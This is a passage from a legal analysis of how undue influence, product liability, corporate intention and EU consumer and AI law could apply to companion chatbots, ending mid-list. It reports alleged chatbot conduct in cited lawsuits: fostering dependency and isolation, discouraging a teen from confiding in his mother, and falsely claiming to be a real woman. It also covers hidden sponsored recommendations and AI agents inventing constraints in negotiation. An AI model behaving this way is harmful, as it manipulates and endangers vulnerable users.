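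Active discouragement should be visible in the chat records. The court would look for messages that criticised the brother or discouraged contact, and check whether they came before the calls stopped. It would need the complete record, because a selection could omit the man's begging for agreement or the chatbot's telling him several times to ring his brother. The brother's conduct would matter too, since advice to keep away from him may have been sensible.

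A damning message does not prove that the man would otherwise have kept in touch. Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025), in *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, suggest comparing what happened with a world without the companion and with a world where the companion was designed more responsibly. Their example is a companion that jealously discourages its user from seeing other people. The second comparison is useful in court because it separates the effect of the bad messages from the effect of having a chatbot to talk to. An expert could feed the man's side of the conversations to a safer version and see what it wrote. This would show how the product could have behaved, but not how the man would have responded.

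How much the cause of a person's isolation matters depends on the legal claim. Undue influence over a gift does not require the recipient to have isolated the giver. Courts found a presumption of undue influence both in the case of Mr Pritler, who had little support before Mrs Osborn found him outside the supermarket, and in *Allcard*, where the sisterhood had itself restricted outside advice. A company that took a large gift from a lonely user could not escape the presumption merely by proving that he was lonely before he used its product.

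California's four factors would treat the possibilities differently. Existing loneliness is evidence of vulnerability, particularly if the company knew about it, and messages that drive other people away are evidence of improper tactics. Substitution is harder to classify because it may leave the man vulnerable by the time he makes a gift, but a chatbot that was only pleasant and always available has not obviously used a tactic against him. A prosecutor in Scotland would have a similar problem even if the offence applied to chatbot companies, because the average effect that Zhao and colleagues measured is too small to make isolation the likely result for any particular user.

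## Fault, gain and remedy when software does the influencing

A claimant who proves that a chatbot changed her behaviour may still have to show that somebody was at fault. The coercive control offences all require some form of guilty mind, though under section 76 in England it is enough that the defendant ought to have known the effect of his conduct. The fraud claims against the Unification Church depended on a deliberate lie. A presumption of undue influence requires neither a guilty mind nor a lie.

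That makes the presumption the easiest of these doctrines to apply to a chatbot. Suppose a user who consults a companion chatbot about every decision gives the company $50,000. Her reliance and the size of the gift could raise the presumption, regardless of the chatbot's objective or whether an employee read its messages. Good intentions would not save the gift, just as they did not save the gift to Mrs Osborn in *Hammond*. But a court usually needs to find fault before it can punish a company or make it pay for a user's breakdown.

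Under US federal consumer law and most state consumer laws, a deceptive-practices claim does not require intent to mislead, as *Deception by Design* points out. The article warns that such claims are still hard to prove when software tailors each message to one person and keeps changing it. A court then has no one advertisement that every customer saw to examine.

### Finding intention in a company that uses software

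If liability depended on intention, a company might escape it by replacing its staff with software. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, propose two ways to prevent this. A court could presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what it does, or it could ignore intention and require reasonable care from the people who design, train and run the program. This standard of care would apply even where a human would be liable only for acting knowingly or recklessly.

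They justify the lower threshold by arguing that rules about what a defendant actually knew exist to protect human freedom. In *Counterman v. Colorado*, the US Supreme Court held that prosecutors in threat cases must show that the speaker had some understanding that his statements were threatening. Otherwise, speakers unsure where the line falls might keep quiet. Software does not censor itself out of fear, but staff at the company facing the penalty may become too cautious. A developer worried about liability could train its model to avoid all talk of family quarrels, even with a woman who needs to hear that her husband is abusing her. That risk is easier to accept when the company faces a claim for compensation rather than a criminal conviction.

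Ayres and Balkin discuss defamation and copyright rather than emotional influence, but their approach also applies to Priya and Theo. A court would consider whether a reasonable company would have foreseen that Theo's messages would keep users away from their friends, and whether the actual company had tested for this and corrected any problems it found.

Gervais and Nay, in *The Phantom Agent*, argue that legal intent was never a report on anyone's inner life. Courts infer it from conduct, and they hold people to contracts that they privately meant as a joke. They also attribute the knowledge of employees to corporations, which have no minds. On this view, a court can treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for one legal purpose and not for another, and the responsibility stays with the people behind the system. They propose five factors:

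- how much the system does on its own initiative
- whether it keeps pursuing a goal when it meets obstacles
- whether its design leads people to rely on it
- how far anyone can explain its behaviour
- whether the company released it in a risky setting, such as health care or contact with children

To test persistence, researchers told an AI agent to build a web server and then created one failure after another, including missing components and a corrupted configuration. In 50 trials, the agent never drifted to a different goal. In a separate experiment, AI agents negotiating with each other sometimes invented constraints to get better terms. These results show that software can persist at a task and bluff, but they reveal little about companionship. The tests in which companion apps pleaded with users who had said goodbye are more relevant.

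If a developer trains a chatbot to maximise session length, and the chatbot does so by exploiting loneliness, Gervais and Nay call the harm "the successful execution of the design goal". This description is more persuasive about the long sessions, which the developer wanted, than about the harm. US tort law treats a result as intended if the defendant knew it was substantially certain to follow, but a company may know that some users will be harmed without being nearly certain that any particular user will be.

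Recklessness fits that situation better. It means consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk, so a court can examine the decision to release the product. Gervais and Nay add that a company cannot safely avoid learning about the risk, because courts can treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge. They would keep criminal law as a last resort and rely mainly on civil claims and regulation.

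### Systems intentionality

In *Rethinking Corporate Groups*, Bant (2025) argues for a third theory, systems intentionality, which holds that a company's state of mind consists in the procedures, policies and practices it actually uses. Bant compares the company to a cook. Someone who follows a cake recipe means to bake a cake, even if a machine beats the eggs or a daydreaming helper folds in the flour. The cook must also know the main steps, since otherwise the cake would be a lucky accident. A company that says its system produced a result by mistake therefore has to prove the mistake.

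From 2015 to 2019, the Australian financial group AMP's automated systems charged dead people for life insurance and financial advice. Bant argues in *Catching the corporate conscience* that AMP knew its clients would die and still ran a system with no working check to stop the charges. Once AMP had been told about the problem and let the system keep running, the inference that it intended the charges became "irresistible".

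The High Court of Australia considered similar reasoning in *Productivity Partners v ACCC* (2024). A college had removed two controls that protected students from a known risk of exploitation. The court unanimously held the college liable for unconscionable conduct and its chief executive liable as an accessory, according to Sparke Helmore's *High Court of Australia rules on corporate systems unconscionability*. Two judges, Gordon and Edelman, used reasoning consistent with Bant's to find that the college had acted knowingly and intentionally.

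*Systems of misconduct* (Bant and Paterson, 2021) explains that the Australian statute does not expressly require a predatory intention, though courts tend to look for one. The statute also covers a "system of conduct", which Cheong and Zou see as a way to deal with exploitative contracts that algorithms produce. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) warns that businesses may struggle to defend automated decisions if they cannot explain them or show they had safeguards against foreseeable harm.

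A chatbot company that removed a reminder to take breaks, because users who saw it left sooner, would be in much the same position as the college. The theory works less well when nobody designed the behaviour. AMP's software did what it was set up to do. A developer that trains a model on users' approval chooses that measure, but the training can produce behaviour that nobody specified or expected. The company probably does not know the main features of such a system on the day of release.

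Edelman described systems that a company builds with the authority of senior people, while Gordon accepted that a system may also grow out of practice. Gordon's account fits chatbots better, because managers may have approved the training objective without approving the flattery that resulted. The case for intention grows stronger as the company receives complaints and test results. A company that keeps running the same model after learning what it does is in AMP's position.

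### Convicting a company in England

Under the traditional identification doctrine in English criminal law, courts could generally convict a company of a crime requiring a guilty mind only if someone who represented its "directing mind and will", typically a director, had committed it. Bant quotes the legal scholar James Gobert's complaint that the doctrine "works best in cases where it is needed least". It works for a family firm whose owner approves every decision, but it is harder to apply in a large company, where several departments may each know only part of what happened and software may carry out the acts in question.

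Parliament has now widened it twice. Since December 2023, a company has been guilty of an economic crime if a senior manager commits it while acting within their actual or apparent authority. HSF Kramer's *Corporate criminal liability* (2026) explains that section 250 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 extended this rule to all offences from 29 June 2026. Whether someone is a senior manager depends on their role, not their job title. The test, according to Withers' *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, is whether they play a significant part in decisions about at least a substantial part of the organisation's activities. Prosecutors need not prove that the company knew about the crime, and Hargreaves' *Section 250* (2026) notes that good compliance procedures are no defence. According to O'Melveny's *Section 250 Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), the rule also covers certain foreign companies,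 which matters because many of the largest chatbot companies are American.

The change makes it easier to hold a company responsible for its managers' offences, but a senior manager must still commit the offence, and a chatbot's messages alone are not enough. Suppose the head of product at Theo's company approved messages that she knew would distress some users. She is probably a senior manager, but she has no intimate or family relationship with Priya, so she has not committed the section 76 offence and the company cannot be guilty through her.

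Section 250 could matter for harassment, which does not require such a relationship. If a company's head of product told her team to keep sending sexual messages to a user who had begged them to stop, the company might be guilty even if its directors knew nothing. The offence of dangerous deployment that McGlynn and colleagues propose would go further, because it would not require a manager to have committed a crime.

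### What the company gains

The sisterhood in *Allcard* received a fortune from one woman. Chatbot companies usually collect small sums from many people, and some of their income comes from third parties. A standard subscription is therefore a poor basis for a claim.

In-app purchases can be different. *The Limits of Artificial Companionship* (Figueroa, 2026) mentions a man who spent $10,000 on such purchases for a virtual girlfriend. Ordinary motives do not easily explain such a sum, and the seller in such cases also controls how the girlfriend behaves. A court might well ask the company to justify keeping the money.

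Longer use benefits the company less directly, because the money it brings in comes mainly from advertisers. The user has given up time, but the company has received nothing it can return to her.

Personal data is a benefit too, because a company can use it to improve its models or choose adverts. But the user still has the information and can seldom put a price on what she disclosed. She would have a better claim if the chatbot had talked her into a particular agreement. If Theo told Priya that he would understand her better once she switched on data sharing, a court could treat her consent as the benefit obtained by influence. It could then cancel the consent and order the company to delete the data.

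Advertising inside a conversation comes closest to the gains in the older cases. Priya might mention a party, and Theo might recommend a perfume without saying that the manufacturer had paid for the recommendation. The deployer earns its fee by using Priya's trust in Theo for the manufacturer's benefit. Figueroa would ban undisclosed promotion in companion conversations, even when users pay for the app. The loss to each user may be trivial, but Figueroa argues that the total is large and that the practice corrupts a setting where people reasonably expect company, not a sales pitch.

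Disclosure would help less here than it does with a search engine. Priya might buy the perfume to please Theo even if she knew she was seeing an advert. A stricter rule would keep adverts outside the conversation, where she could judge them without feeling she was turning down a friend.

### What a court could order

Suppose Priya has paid £15 a month for a year and spent another £4,000 on virtual gifts for Theo. She has also lost her friends and her job. If she proves undue influence, a court could rescind her contracts, but rescission requires each side to return what it received, and she cannot return a year of conversations. The English Court of Appeal faced a similar difficulty in *O'Sullivan v Management Agency and Music Ltd* (1985). It set aside contracts that companies linked to the singer Gilbert O'Sullivan's manager had obtained through undue influence, even though both sides had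 already performed them. The companies had to give up their profits but could keep reasonable pay for their work.

Under that approach, Theo's company might keep much of the £180 in subscription fees, because running the conversations cost money and Priya received a service. It would probably have to return nearly all of the £4,000, since a virtual bouquet costs almost nothing to supply.

Damages could cover the lost job, but presumed undue influence does not normally entitle a claimant to damages. Priya would need to prove that a separate wrong, such as deceit or negligence, caused her loss. American claimants have mostly tried product liability. McGlynn and colleagues want legislation to give people a clear right to sue chatbot services for harm. Time and friendships would still have no market price. English courts award money for psychiatric illness but generally not for ordinary unhappiness,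 so a user who drifted away from her friends without becoming ill might recover nothing. A changed belief usually leaves nothing to return and no loss to measure.

If the company owed Priya a fiduciary duty, a court could make it surrender its profits even if she had lost nothing. This remedy would suit the perfume advert, because the court would take the deployer's fee without deciding whether she overpaid. The sums in individual cases would be tiny, since OpenAI's advertising revenue in August 2026, spread over ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users, comes to less than a dollar per user per year. Only a group claim or a regulator could make the remedy worth pursuing. For cases where fault is too hard to prove, Gervais and Nay suggest compulsory insurance and shared compensation funds. These would spread the cost but might weaken each company's incentive to improve its product.

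Unlike any of the payments, an order to change the design would directly protect future users. The order would have to name a specific feature, such as messages that ask users to stay after they say goodbye. Gervais and Nay would require companies to keep logs and records of each version, and would let courts draw conclusions against a company that cannot reconstruct what its system did.

A sudden change can also hurt the people it is meant to protect. Figueroa cites reports that a group of women in China suffered psychological distress in 2023 when a popular "boyfriend app" closed abruptly. A court that ordered major changes to Theo would have to consider giving users notice and help with the transition.

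### Dividing responsibility

Several companies may have shaped the same conversation. One may train the basic model, another may adjust it and a third may offer it to the public. Ayres and Balkin compare them to the firms that supply parts for a finished product, and each would owe a duty suited to its role. Gervais and Nay warn that without such a division of duties, every company can blame the software for acting on its own.

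| Party | What it controls | What it may gain | When it should be responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Training objective, training data, testing | Licence fees, or direct sales if it is also the deployer | The harmful tendency came from training, or it hid a known risk |
| Deployer | Instructions, memory, prices, safeguards | Subscriptions, purchases, advertising fees | It received the user's money, or failed to act on risks it could see |
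| Advertiser | The promotion it pays for | Sales | It paid for promotion that exploited users' trust |
| Creator of the persona | The character's description | Often nothing | It deliberately wrote harmful conduct into the character |

The remedy also affects whom a user should sue. She can recover a payment only from someone who received it, usually the deployer. For damages, she has to find out who could have prevented the harm. An amateur who writes a jealous boyfriend character and shares it for free has gained nothing and cannot see what happens to the people who use it, but the platform that hosts and recommends the character can.

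Responsibility may be harder to divide between companies that work closely together. Bant argues that a corporate group or a network of independent firms can operate as one coordinated system, and that a company is directly responsible for a system it has adopted or authorised. A developer might meet that description if it shares the revenue from a companion app and sets targets for how long users stay, but it normally would not if it only licenses its model.

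The put-on-inquiry rule for banks could be a model for treating the advertiser. When Priya buys the perfume, her contract may be with the manufacturer, even though Theo persuaded her. The manufacturer would then be like a bank that takes a wife's guarantee after her husband has pressed her to sign. If it paid for a place in an affectionate conversation, it knew enough to be put on inquiry. It could protect itself by insisting on a clear label and a chance to cancel. If it did neither, it would risk losing the sale.

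A deployer is more like the husband, because its own product did the influencing, but the law could still require it to take a few fixed steps when a simple trigger occurs. Vulnerability alone would be too broad a trigger. Anthropic's researchers found a severely vulnerable user in about one conversation in 300, so a million daily conversations would include more than 3,000 with such users. A narrower rule could apply when warning signs coincide with an unusual payment, for example when a user who has written that she has nobody else tries to spend £2,000 in an evening.

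The company would then delay the payment and tell her, in its own name rather than Theo's, who would receive the money. It would also urge her to speak to someone with no stake in the decision. If it skipped these steps, it would have to return the payment.

A deployer that takes these steps should not get the full protection that a careful bank gets under *Etridge*, because the deployer could then let Theo influence Priya for months and protect itself with one warning. The steps should count as evidence that she chose freely, but she should still be able to show that the warning made no difference. The trigger should depend on what the company's systems have recorded, whether or not an employee has read it, because otherwise companies would have a reason not to look.

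## Lawsuits against chatbot makers and the free-speech defence

Most people who have sued chatbot companies so far want compensation for a death or illness, not the return of a gift. Their complaints describe dependency and isolation at length, but the legal claims are usually product liability, negligence and consumer protection. Two cases about teenagers set this pattern.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

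Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. He had spent months on Character.AI, an app for talking to fictional characters, mostly talking to one based on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued that October. She claimed he had become addicted, according to a summary by AEI, a US think tank. Her complaint alleged that he grew withdrawn, spent more and more time alone in his bedroom and quit the school basketball team. It also cited a journal entry in which he wrote that he could not go a single day without the character. As Quimbee recounts their last exchange, he asked whether the character wanted him to come home to her, and it said yes moments before he died.

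Garcia sued the company, its two founders and Google, which had licensed the company's technology. *In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech* lists her claims as product liability, negligence, wrongful death, unjust enrichment, intentional infliction of emotional distress and breach of Florida's law on deceptive trade practices. The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case. As in *Odorizzi*, the judge had to assume at that stage that the alleged facts were true.

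Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go ahead on 21 May 2025, according to Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025). She dismissed the emotional distress claim because the alleged conduct was not outrageous enough, according to Reason. She allowed the product liability claims only where they arose from defects in the app, not from ideas or expressions within it. A missing age check is clearly a defect in the app, but the character's "yes" looks more like an expression. Messages like that matter most for a law about influence.

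The unjust enrichment claim also survived. It comes closest to undue influence, because it would require a company to give up a benefit that it would be unfair to keep. But Garcia did not have to prove a relationship of influence, and Conway did not consider whether there was one.

Google and Character Technologies agreed to settle in January 2026 (Browning, *Stealing Hearts, and Data*, 2026). The settlement covered four related suits, its terms are confidential, and the companies admitted no liability (OpenClassActions, *Character.AI & Google Settle Teen Chatbot Harm Lawsuits*, 2026). As a result, no jury decided whether the chatbot caused Sewell's death, and no appeal court reviewed Conway's reasoning.

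### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in 2024 and died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. They alleged in their complaint that ChatGPT had moved into "the role of confidant and therapist", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*.

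According to the complaint, when Adam mentioned his brother, ChatGPT replied that his brother had "only met the version of you you let him see", whereas it had seen everything and was still his friend. It allegedly told him it was wise, for the time being, not to open up to his mother. When he wrote that he wanted to leave a sign of his plans where someone might find it and stop him, it allegedly urged him not to leave one. If the quotations are accurate and fairly chosen, they are much closer to active discouragement than the claims of special connection that Moore and colleagues counted in chat logs.

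OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. In its answer to the complaint, it said that he had broken its terms of use, that he had been at risk before he used the product, and that ChatGPT had told him more than 100 times to seek help. Both sides' accounts of the conversations could be accurate.

The parents also allege, according to Bloomberg Law, that OpenAI could detect and stop dangerous conversations, and that it used such tools to block requests for copyrighted material but not to end talk of self-harm. This would help to prove carelessness without any finding that ChatGPT or OpenAI intended to influence Adam.

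On 3 February 2026 a San Francisco judge grouped *Raine* with 11 other suits for joint management and paused them all until a new judge took over. OpenAI supported the grouping and Adam's father opposed it, according to the order in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (Superior Court of California, 2026). The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports that the group had grown to 33 suits before Judge Ethan Schulman by December 2026. Nobody had yet established whether OpenAI was liable.

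### Later suits by families and states

At least ten lawsuits against OpenAI and Character Technologies were known at the end of 2025 (Psychiatric Times (2026)). Seven were filed on one day in November on behalf of six adults and a teenager, and four of these seven people had died by suicide. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI released its model GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was sycophantic and psychologically manipulative (Fortune (2025)).

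The lawyers in those seven cases asked the court to group them with *Raine*. In their request, they allege that ChatGPT creates dependency by storing intimate details, imitating human empathy, affirming users' emotions, pressing them to continue and being available at every hour, so that it can take the place of human relationships. The first four resemble things a person might do to gain influence, but constant availability is also a feature of telephone helplines.

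The 33 grouped suits are the best count available, but they exclude suits in federal courts and suits by states. In one federal case, the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and himself in Connecticut, alleges that ChatGPT validated his belief that she was spying on him (The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*). His mother's estate is suing separately in the California group. Families of people shot at a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, filed seven more federal suits in April 2026, alleging that OpenAI failed to report the shooter's conversations to the authorities (Michigan Public (2026)). Later suits also allege that public relations officials overruled the safety team, which OpenAI disputes (OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026)). The Tumbler Ridge cases mainly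 concern a duty to warn others and have little to do with influence over the user.

States have also sued. Kentucky sued Character Technologies in early 2026, and in June Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. Calvert (2026), in *Why Regulate Chatbots?*, expects Florida's complaint to give other plaintiffs a model and show legislators which features to prohibit, even if the state loses. On 14 October eight more states filed suits: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. As Bernard and Hendrix (2026) note in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, nine state courts are therefore considering many of the same claims.

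Those eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of telling the public that its products were safe when they were not. They treat sycophancy and imitated emotion as evidence that the company manipulates users and makes them dependent. But a court could find that OpenAI misled parents about safety without deciding how much influence a chatbot may have over a child.

Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents many of the families, describes ChatGPT's "predatory manipulation" in three suits from October 2026. It lists claims of product liability, negligence, invasion of privacy, manslaughter, wrongful death and aiding suicide, but not undue influence, coercive control or elder abuse. No court appears to have ruled on any of the last three in a case against a chatbot company.

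This is largely because most of these users gave the company nothing beyond a subscription fee. Even the death of Thongbue Wongbandue, which Browning describes, may not fit the doctrine. He was a 76-year-old retired chef who had trouble thinking clearly after a stroke. A Meta chatbot called "Big sis Billie" repeatedly assured him that it was a real woman and invited him to an address in New York. He fell on the way there and died three days later. He was vulnerable and the chatbot deceived him, but he had not given Meta any property that a court could return.

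### Why lawyers choose product claims

Baker McKenzie finds that plaintiffs typically combine product liability and negligence claims. In strict product liability, a plaintiff must prove that a product was defective and that the defect injured someone, but not that the maker was careless. This avoids most of the difficulties with intention and directing minds, because a jury can examine the software instead of anyone's state of mind.

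Gordon-Tapiero argues in *A Liability Framework for AI Companions* that two established kinds of defect apply to companion chatbots. A chatbot has a design defect if its maker built it to maximise engagement and encourage dependency to the point of addiction. A company is liable for failure to warn if it knows its chatbot harms vulnerable users and does not tell them. Gordon-Tapiero thinks courts could decide case by case what counts as defective, and that the risk of paying damages would push companies to make chatbots safer while preserving their benefits for users.

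| Claim | What the claimant must prove | Usual result | Main difficulty with chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design defect | An unreasonably dangerous design caused the injury | Damages | Whether a chatbot is a product |
| Failure to warn | The company did not disclose a risk, and a warning would have helped | Damages | Many users ignore warnings |
| Negligence | The company owed a duty of care and broke it, causing harm | Damages | Whether the duty extends to conversations |
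| Deceptive practices | The company misled consumers | Penalties, refunds or an order to stop | Mostly covers what the company told the public |
| Presumed undue influence | A relationship of influence led to a transaction that calls for an explanation | Cancellation of the transaction | Most users made no such transaction |

The framework is more persuasive on design than on warnings. A notice that a companion may be addictive would do little for a user who already depends on it, just as advice from a solicitor does little for a wife who is afraid of her husband. Even on design, juries would have to decide how much attachment makes a companion defective. A product is not defective just because people enjoy returning to it, and product liability law does not define where enjoyment ends and dependency begins. Juries would also face the same uncertainty about cause that affects any claim of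 isolation.

OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, so the stricter rules on products do not apply to it. This argument has some support in California law, where the judge in a large group of social media cases held that the platforms were not products but let negligence claims proceed. If Schulman took the same view of ChatGPT, the families could still win, but they would have to prove that OpenAI was careless.

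### Whether chatbot output is protected speech

The First Amendment limits lawsuits as well as statutes, because an award of damages can silence a speaker as effectively as a ban. Character Technologies relied on a long line of cases in which courts had dismissed claims that films, songs and games caused a suicide or a killing. In its motion, the company said that courts had "consistently applied the First Amendment" to end such cases at the outset (AEI). It also argued that users had a right to receive the text its characters generated.

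Conway was not persuaded that a chatbot should be treated like films and games just because it produces words. She wrote that the defendants had failed to explain why "words strung together by an LLM are speech", according to Courthouse News, and that she was "not prepared to hold" that they were. Because she added the qualification "at this stage", which Reason quotes, she could still decide otherwise after seeing evidence.

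Conway held only that the company had not yet shown that its chatbot's outputs were protected speech, but some accounts made the ruling sound more definite. Tech Justice Law, which represented Garcia, concluded that the outputs "are not protected speech" because no human intended to express them.

Even if the output is speech, a free-speech defence needs someone who holds a right to it, and a language model has no constitutional rights. The company could call the output its own expression because it chose the training and the instructions, but claiming to have written the character's words would make it harder to argue that it could not have foreseen them. Software also may not express its maker's views. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), Justice Amy Coney Barrett questioned whether the First Amendment protects decisions that a company has handed over to an algorithm. Tech Justice Law says that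 Conway relied on this opinion.

Users have the stronger claim. Conway accepted that Character Technologies could assert its users' right to receive the chatbot's "speech", according to AM 590 The Answer's *In lawsuit over teen's death, judge rejects arguments*. That right does not depend on whether software can intend anything. Someone who asks a chatbot to explain the case against a war has an interest in reading the answer, and a government that banned such answers would be controlling what that person may learn.

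Critics of the ruling make this point more broadly. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, by the free-speech group FIRE, called Conway's analysis cursory. Barthold (2026), in *AI and the First Amendment*, argues that AI output is speech, not conduct, and that treating it otherwise would let the government decide what AI may say. The critics are probably right that the output should count as speech, because otherwise a state could forbid chatbots to criticise its governor.

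But that would not decide a case like Garcia's. Mary Anne Franks, a law professor quoted in Bloomberg Law's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*, notes that the Constitution does not protect all speech and that some states make it a crime to tell someone to commit suicide. A defender of free expression in the same article worried that artists will avoid difficult subjects if a jury can find them liable because a tiny fraction of their audience behaved harmfully. That worry is reasonable for a novel, which is the same for every reader, but it has less force when a product is replying to one person who has just said that he wants to die.

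Courts have added little since. In April 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg let the Soelberg estate's federal case continue, but he decided only whether it had to wait for the California group (Daily Journal). A better test may come from Florida, where a widow alleges that ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the attack at Florida State University that killed her husband. OpenAI moved to dismiss her suit, arguing that it could not have known his plans and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). In October she replied that the First Amendment does not shield the company's conduct (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). The case concerns help with a crime, so a ruling might not extend to a companion chatbot that only fosters attachment.

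### Immunity under Section 230

A second possible defence is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law that protects internet platforms from liability for content that other people create. If a user libels his neighbour on a social network, the neighbour can sue the user but usually not the network. Ballard Spahr (2024) treated Section 230's application to generative AI as an open question.

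The immunity defence fits chatbots badly, because the company's own software composed the messages that Adam Raine received. A company could reply that the model learned from text that other people wrote, or that a user invented the character. Both replies are weak, because a model normally generates new sentences, and the person who described a character did not write the character's later messages to Sewell. The immunity would fit better if a chatbot repeated a harmful passage from someone else's website word for word.

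A Section 230 defence also conflicts with the free-speech defence, because a company that says the output is its own protected expression can hardly also claim that somebody else created it. Character Technologies did not rely on Section 230 in its motion to dismiss, so Conway's ruling does not settle whether the law protects chatbot makers. Stan (2026), in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*, writes that courts have rejected the Section 230 defence for chatbots, but the clearest rulings concern social media. In November 2025 a California judge again refused to apply Section 230 to claims that platforms harm young users' mental health, and sent three cases to trial (Atkins (2025), in *Social Media Apps Must Face Jury After Section 230 Loss*). Those plaintiffs had to separate the platform's design from other people's posts, which chatbot users have less need to do because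 the company supplies both the design and the words.

### Persuasion or exploitation

If a state made chatbot companies liable for "excessive influence" over their users, the free-speech objection would be that liability depends on how persuasive the speech is. In the political experiments by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, the most persuasive models made the most factual claims. A company could reduce its legal risk by making its chatbot argue worse, even when the chatbot was right. Officials could also find influence excessive mainly when they disliked the conclusion.

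The reply to the free-speech defence is that courts have long regulated influence within relationships without banning opinions. Miss Skinner remained free to preach obedience after *Allcard*, and the majority in *Molko* similarly distinguished belief from conduct. If a court makes a company return $50,000 to a dependent user who could not choose freely, the company loses only what it gained from that user and can still send the same messages to everyone else.

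That reply works well for gifts, but most current plaintiffs want damages for harm caused by words. Calling the words "exploitation" does not turn them into conduct, so plaintiffs must show some fact besides the persuasiveness of the message, such as a payment, a hidden sponsor, a false promise of safety or a known danger to the user.

The family of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died by suicide in April 2026, alleges in a lawsuit that ChatGPT acted as a philosophy mentor and introduced dark ideas he had not asked about. The free-speech objection is strong if the alleged defect is the philosophy, because he could have borrowed the same Stoic authors from a library. But the family also alleges that he asked ChatGPT whether he should kill himself, and that it neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services. A court can require a company to respond to a child in danger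 without judging the philosophy. The same reasoning applies to the messages that allegedly steered Adam Raine away from his mother, since a rule against discouraging a suicidal child from seeking help takes no side in a public debate.

Priya's case is harder. She is an adult, she likes Theo, and her subscription is an ordinary price for what she gets. If Theo says that her friends do not deserve her, a human friend could lawfully tell her the same. The company's best argument is that she wants to hear it. Her best answer is that Theo, unlike a friend, was trained with an objective that rewards keeping her at home, but she would have to prove it. Unless she could do so or had made a large payment, an American court would probably treat Theo's remark as protected speech, even if it left her very lonely.

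## Statutes that already restrict undue or manipulative influence

A legislature can ban a method of influence in advance, so that regulators can act before anyone is harmed. The European Union has done this in two laws, one of which uses the phrase "undue influence". American states have mostly required safety features in companion chatbots, and Chinese regulators have drafted rules that directly target dependency.

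### "Undue influence" in European consumer law

The European Union's *Unfair Commercial Practices Directive* (2005) sets out which business practices toward consumers member states must prohibit by law. It treats a practice as "aggressive" if harassment, coercion or undue influence significantly impairs the average consumer's freedom of choice and leads to a decision about a product that the consumer would not otherwise have made. Undue influence means "exploiting a position of power in relation to the consumer" to apply pressure, with or without physical force, in a way that significantly limits the consumer's ability to make an informed decision. This definition remains in the consolidated text of 27 September 2026 (European Union, 2026).

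A claimant must show different things under the Directive than under the equitable doctrine of undue influence. The equitable doctrine is concerned with trust, and an English court could undo Mr Pritler's gift even though Mrs Osborn had put no pressure on him. The Directive requires both power and pressure, so it would not have covered her conduct. It also contains no presumption of undue influence, and member states decide who bears the burden of proof.

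In deciding whether a practice is aggressive, courts and regulators must consider:

- its timing, location, nature and persistence
- threatening or abusive language or behaviour
- exploitation of a misfortune that the trader knows about and that is grave enough to impair the consumer's judgement
- burdensome obstacles to cancelling a contract or switching to another product
- threats to do something unlawful

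The first item resembles the signs of overpersuasion in *Odorizzi*, but the one about cancelling has no counterpart there, and it suits subscriptions well.

The remedies also differ, because a court or regulator can order a trader to stop an unfair practice without proof of loss, intention or negligence. The original Directive did not affect contract law, so a breach did not by itself cancel a contract. Since 2022, an amendment has required member states to give consumers harmed by unfair practices access to remedies such as compensation and, where relevant, an end to the contract.

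Suppose Priya lives in Dublin, where EU law applies, and tries to cancel her subscription to Theo. Keeping or ending a subscription counts as a decision about a product. If Theo tells her that it will be alone without her, the company is applying pressure as she decides. A regulator could argue that the company holds a position of power because it stores her secrets and controls a character she loves. If she had told Theo that her mother had just died, the regulator could also argue that the company exploited a known misfortune, but it would have to show that the company was aware of what Priya had typed.

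The Directive is much weaker on isolation. When Theo sneers at her friends and she stays in on a Friday night, her decision is about her friends rather than a product, so the regulator would have to connect the remark to her continued subscription.

The secret perfume advert is an easier case, because hiding a message's commercial purpose can be a misleading omission. The advert would break the rule if hiding that purpose was likely to lead an average consumer to buy something they would not otherwise buy.

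The test for aggressive practices also uses the average consumer, meaning someone reasonably well informed and observant. SciencesPo's DIGILAW Clinique, a law clinic that studied companion chatbots with the European consumer organisation BEUC, objects that this test overlooks the imbalance of power between platforms and users. If a company aims a practice at a particular group, the Directive instead uses the average member of that group, so a regulator could judge an app marketed to lonely people by its effect on the average lonely person. A similar rule protects people who are foreseeably vulnerable because of infirmity, age or credulity. But Theo writes each message for Priya alone, and she may not resemble the average member of any group.

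### What Article 5 of the AI Act prohibits

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, covers more than purchases. Its Article 5 bans certain practices, and the bans have applied since 2 February 2025, according to the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*. A company that breaks them risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

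Article 5(1)(a), on manipulation, applies only when four conditions hold together:

1. A company places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
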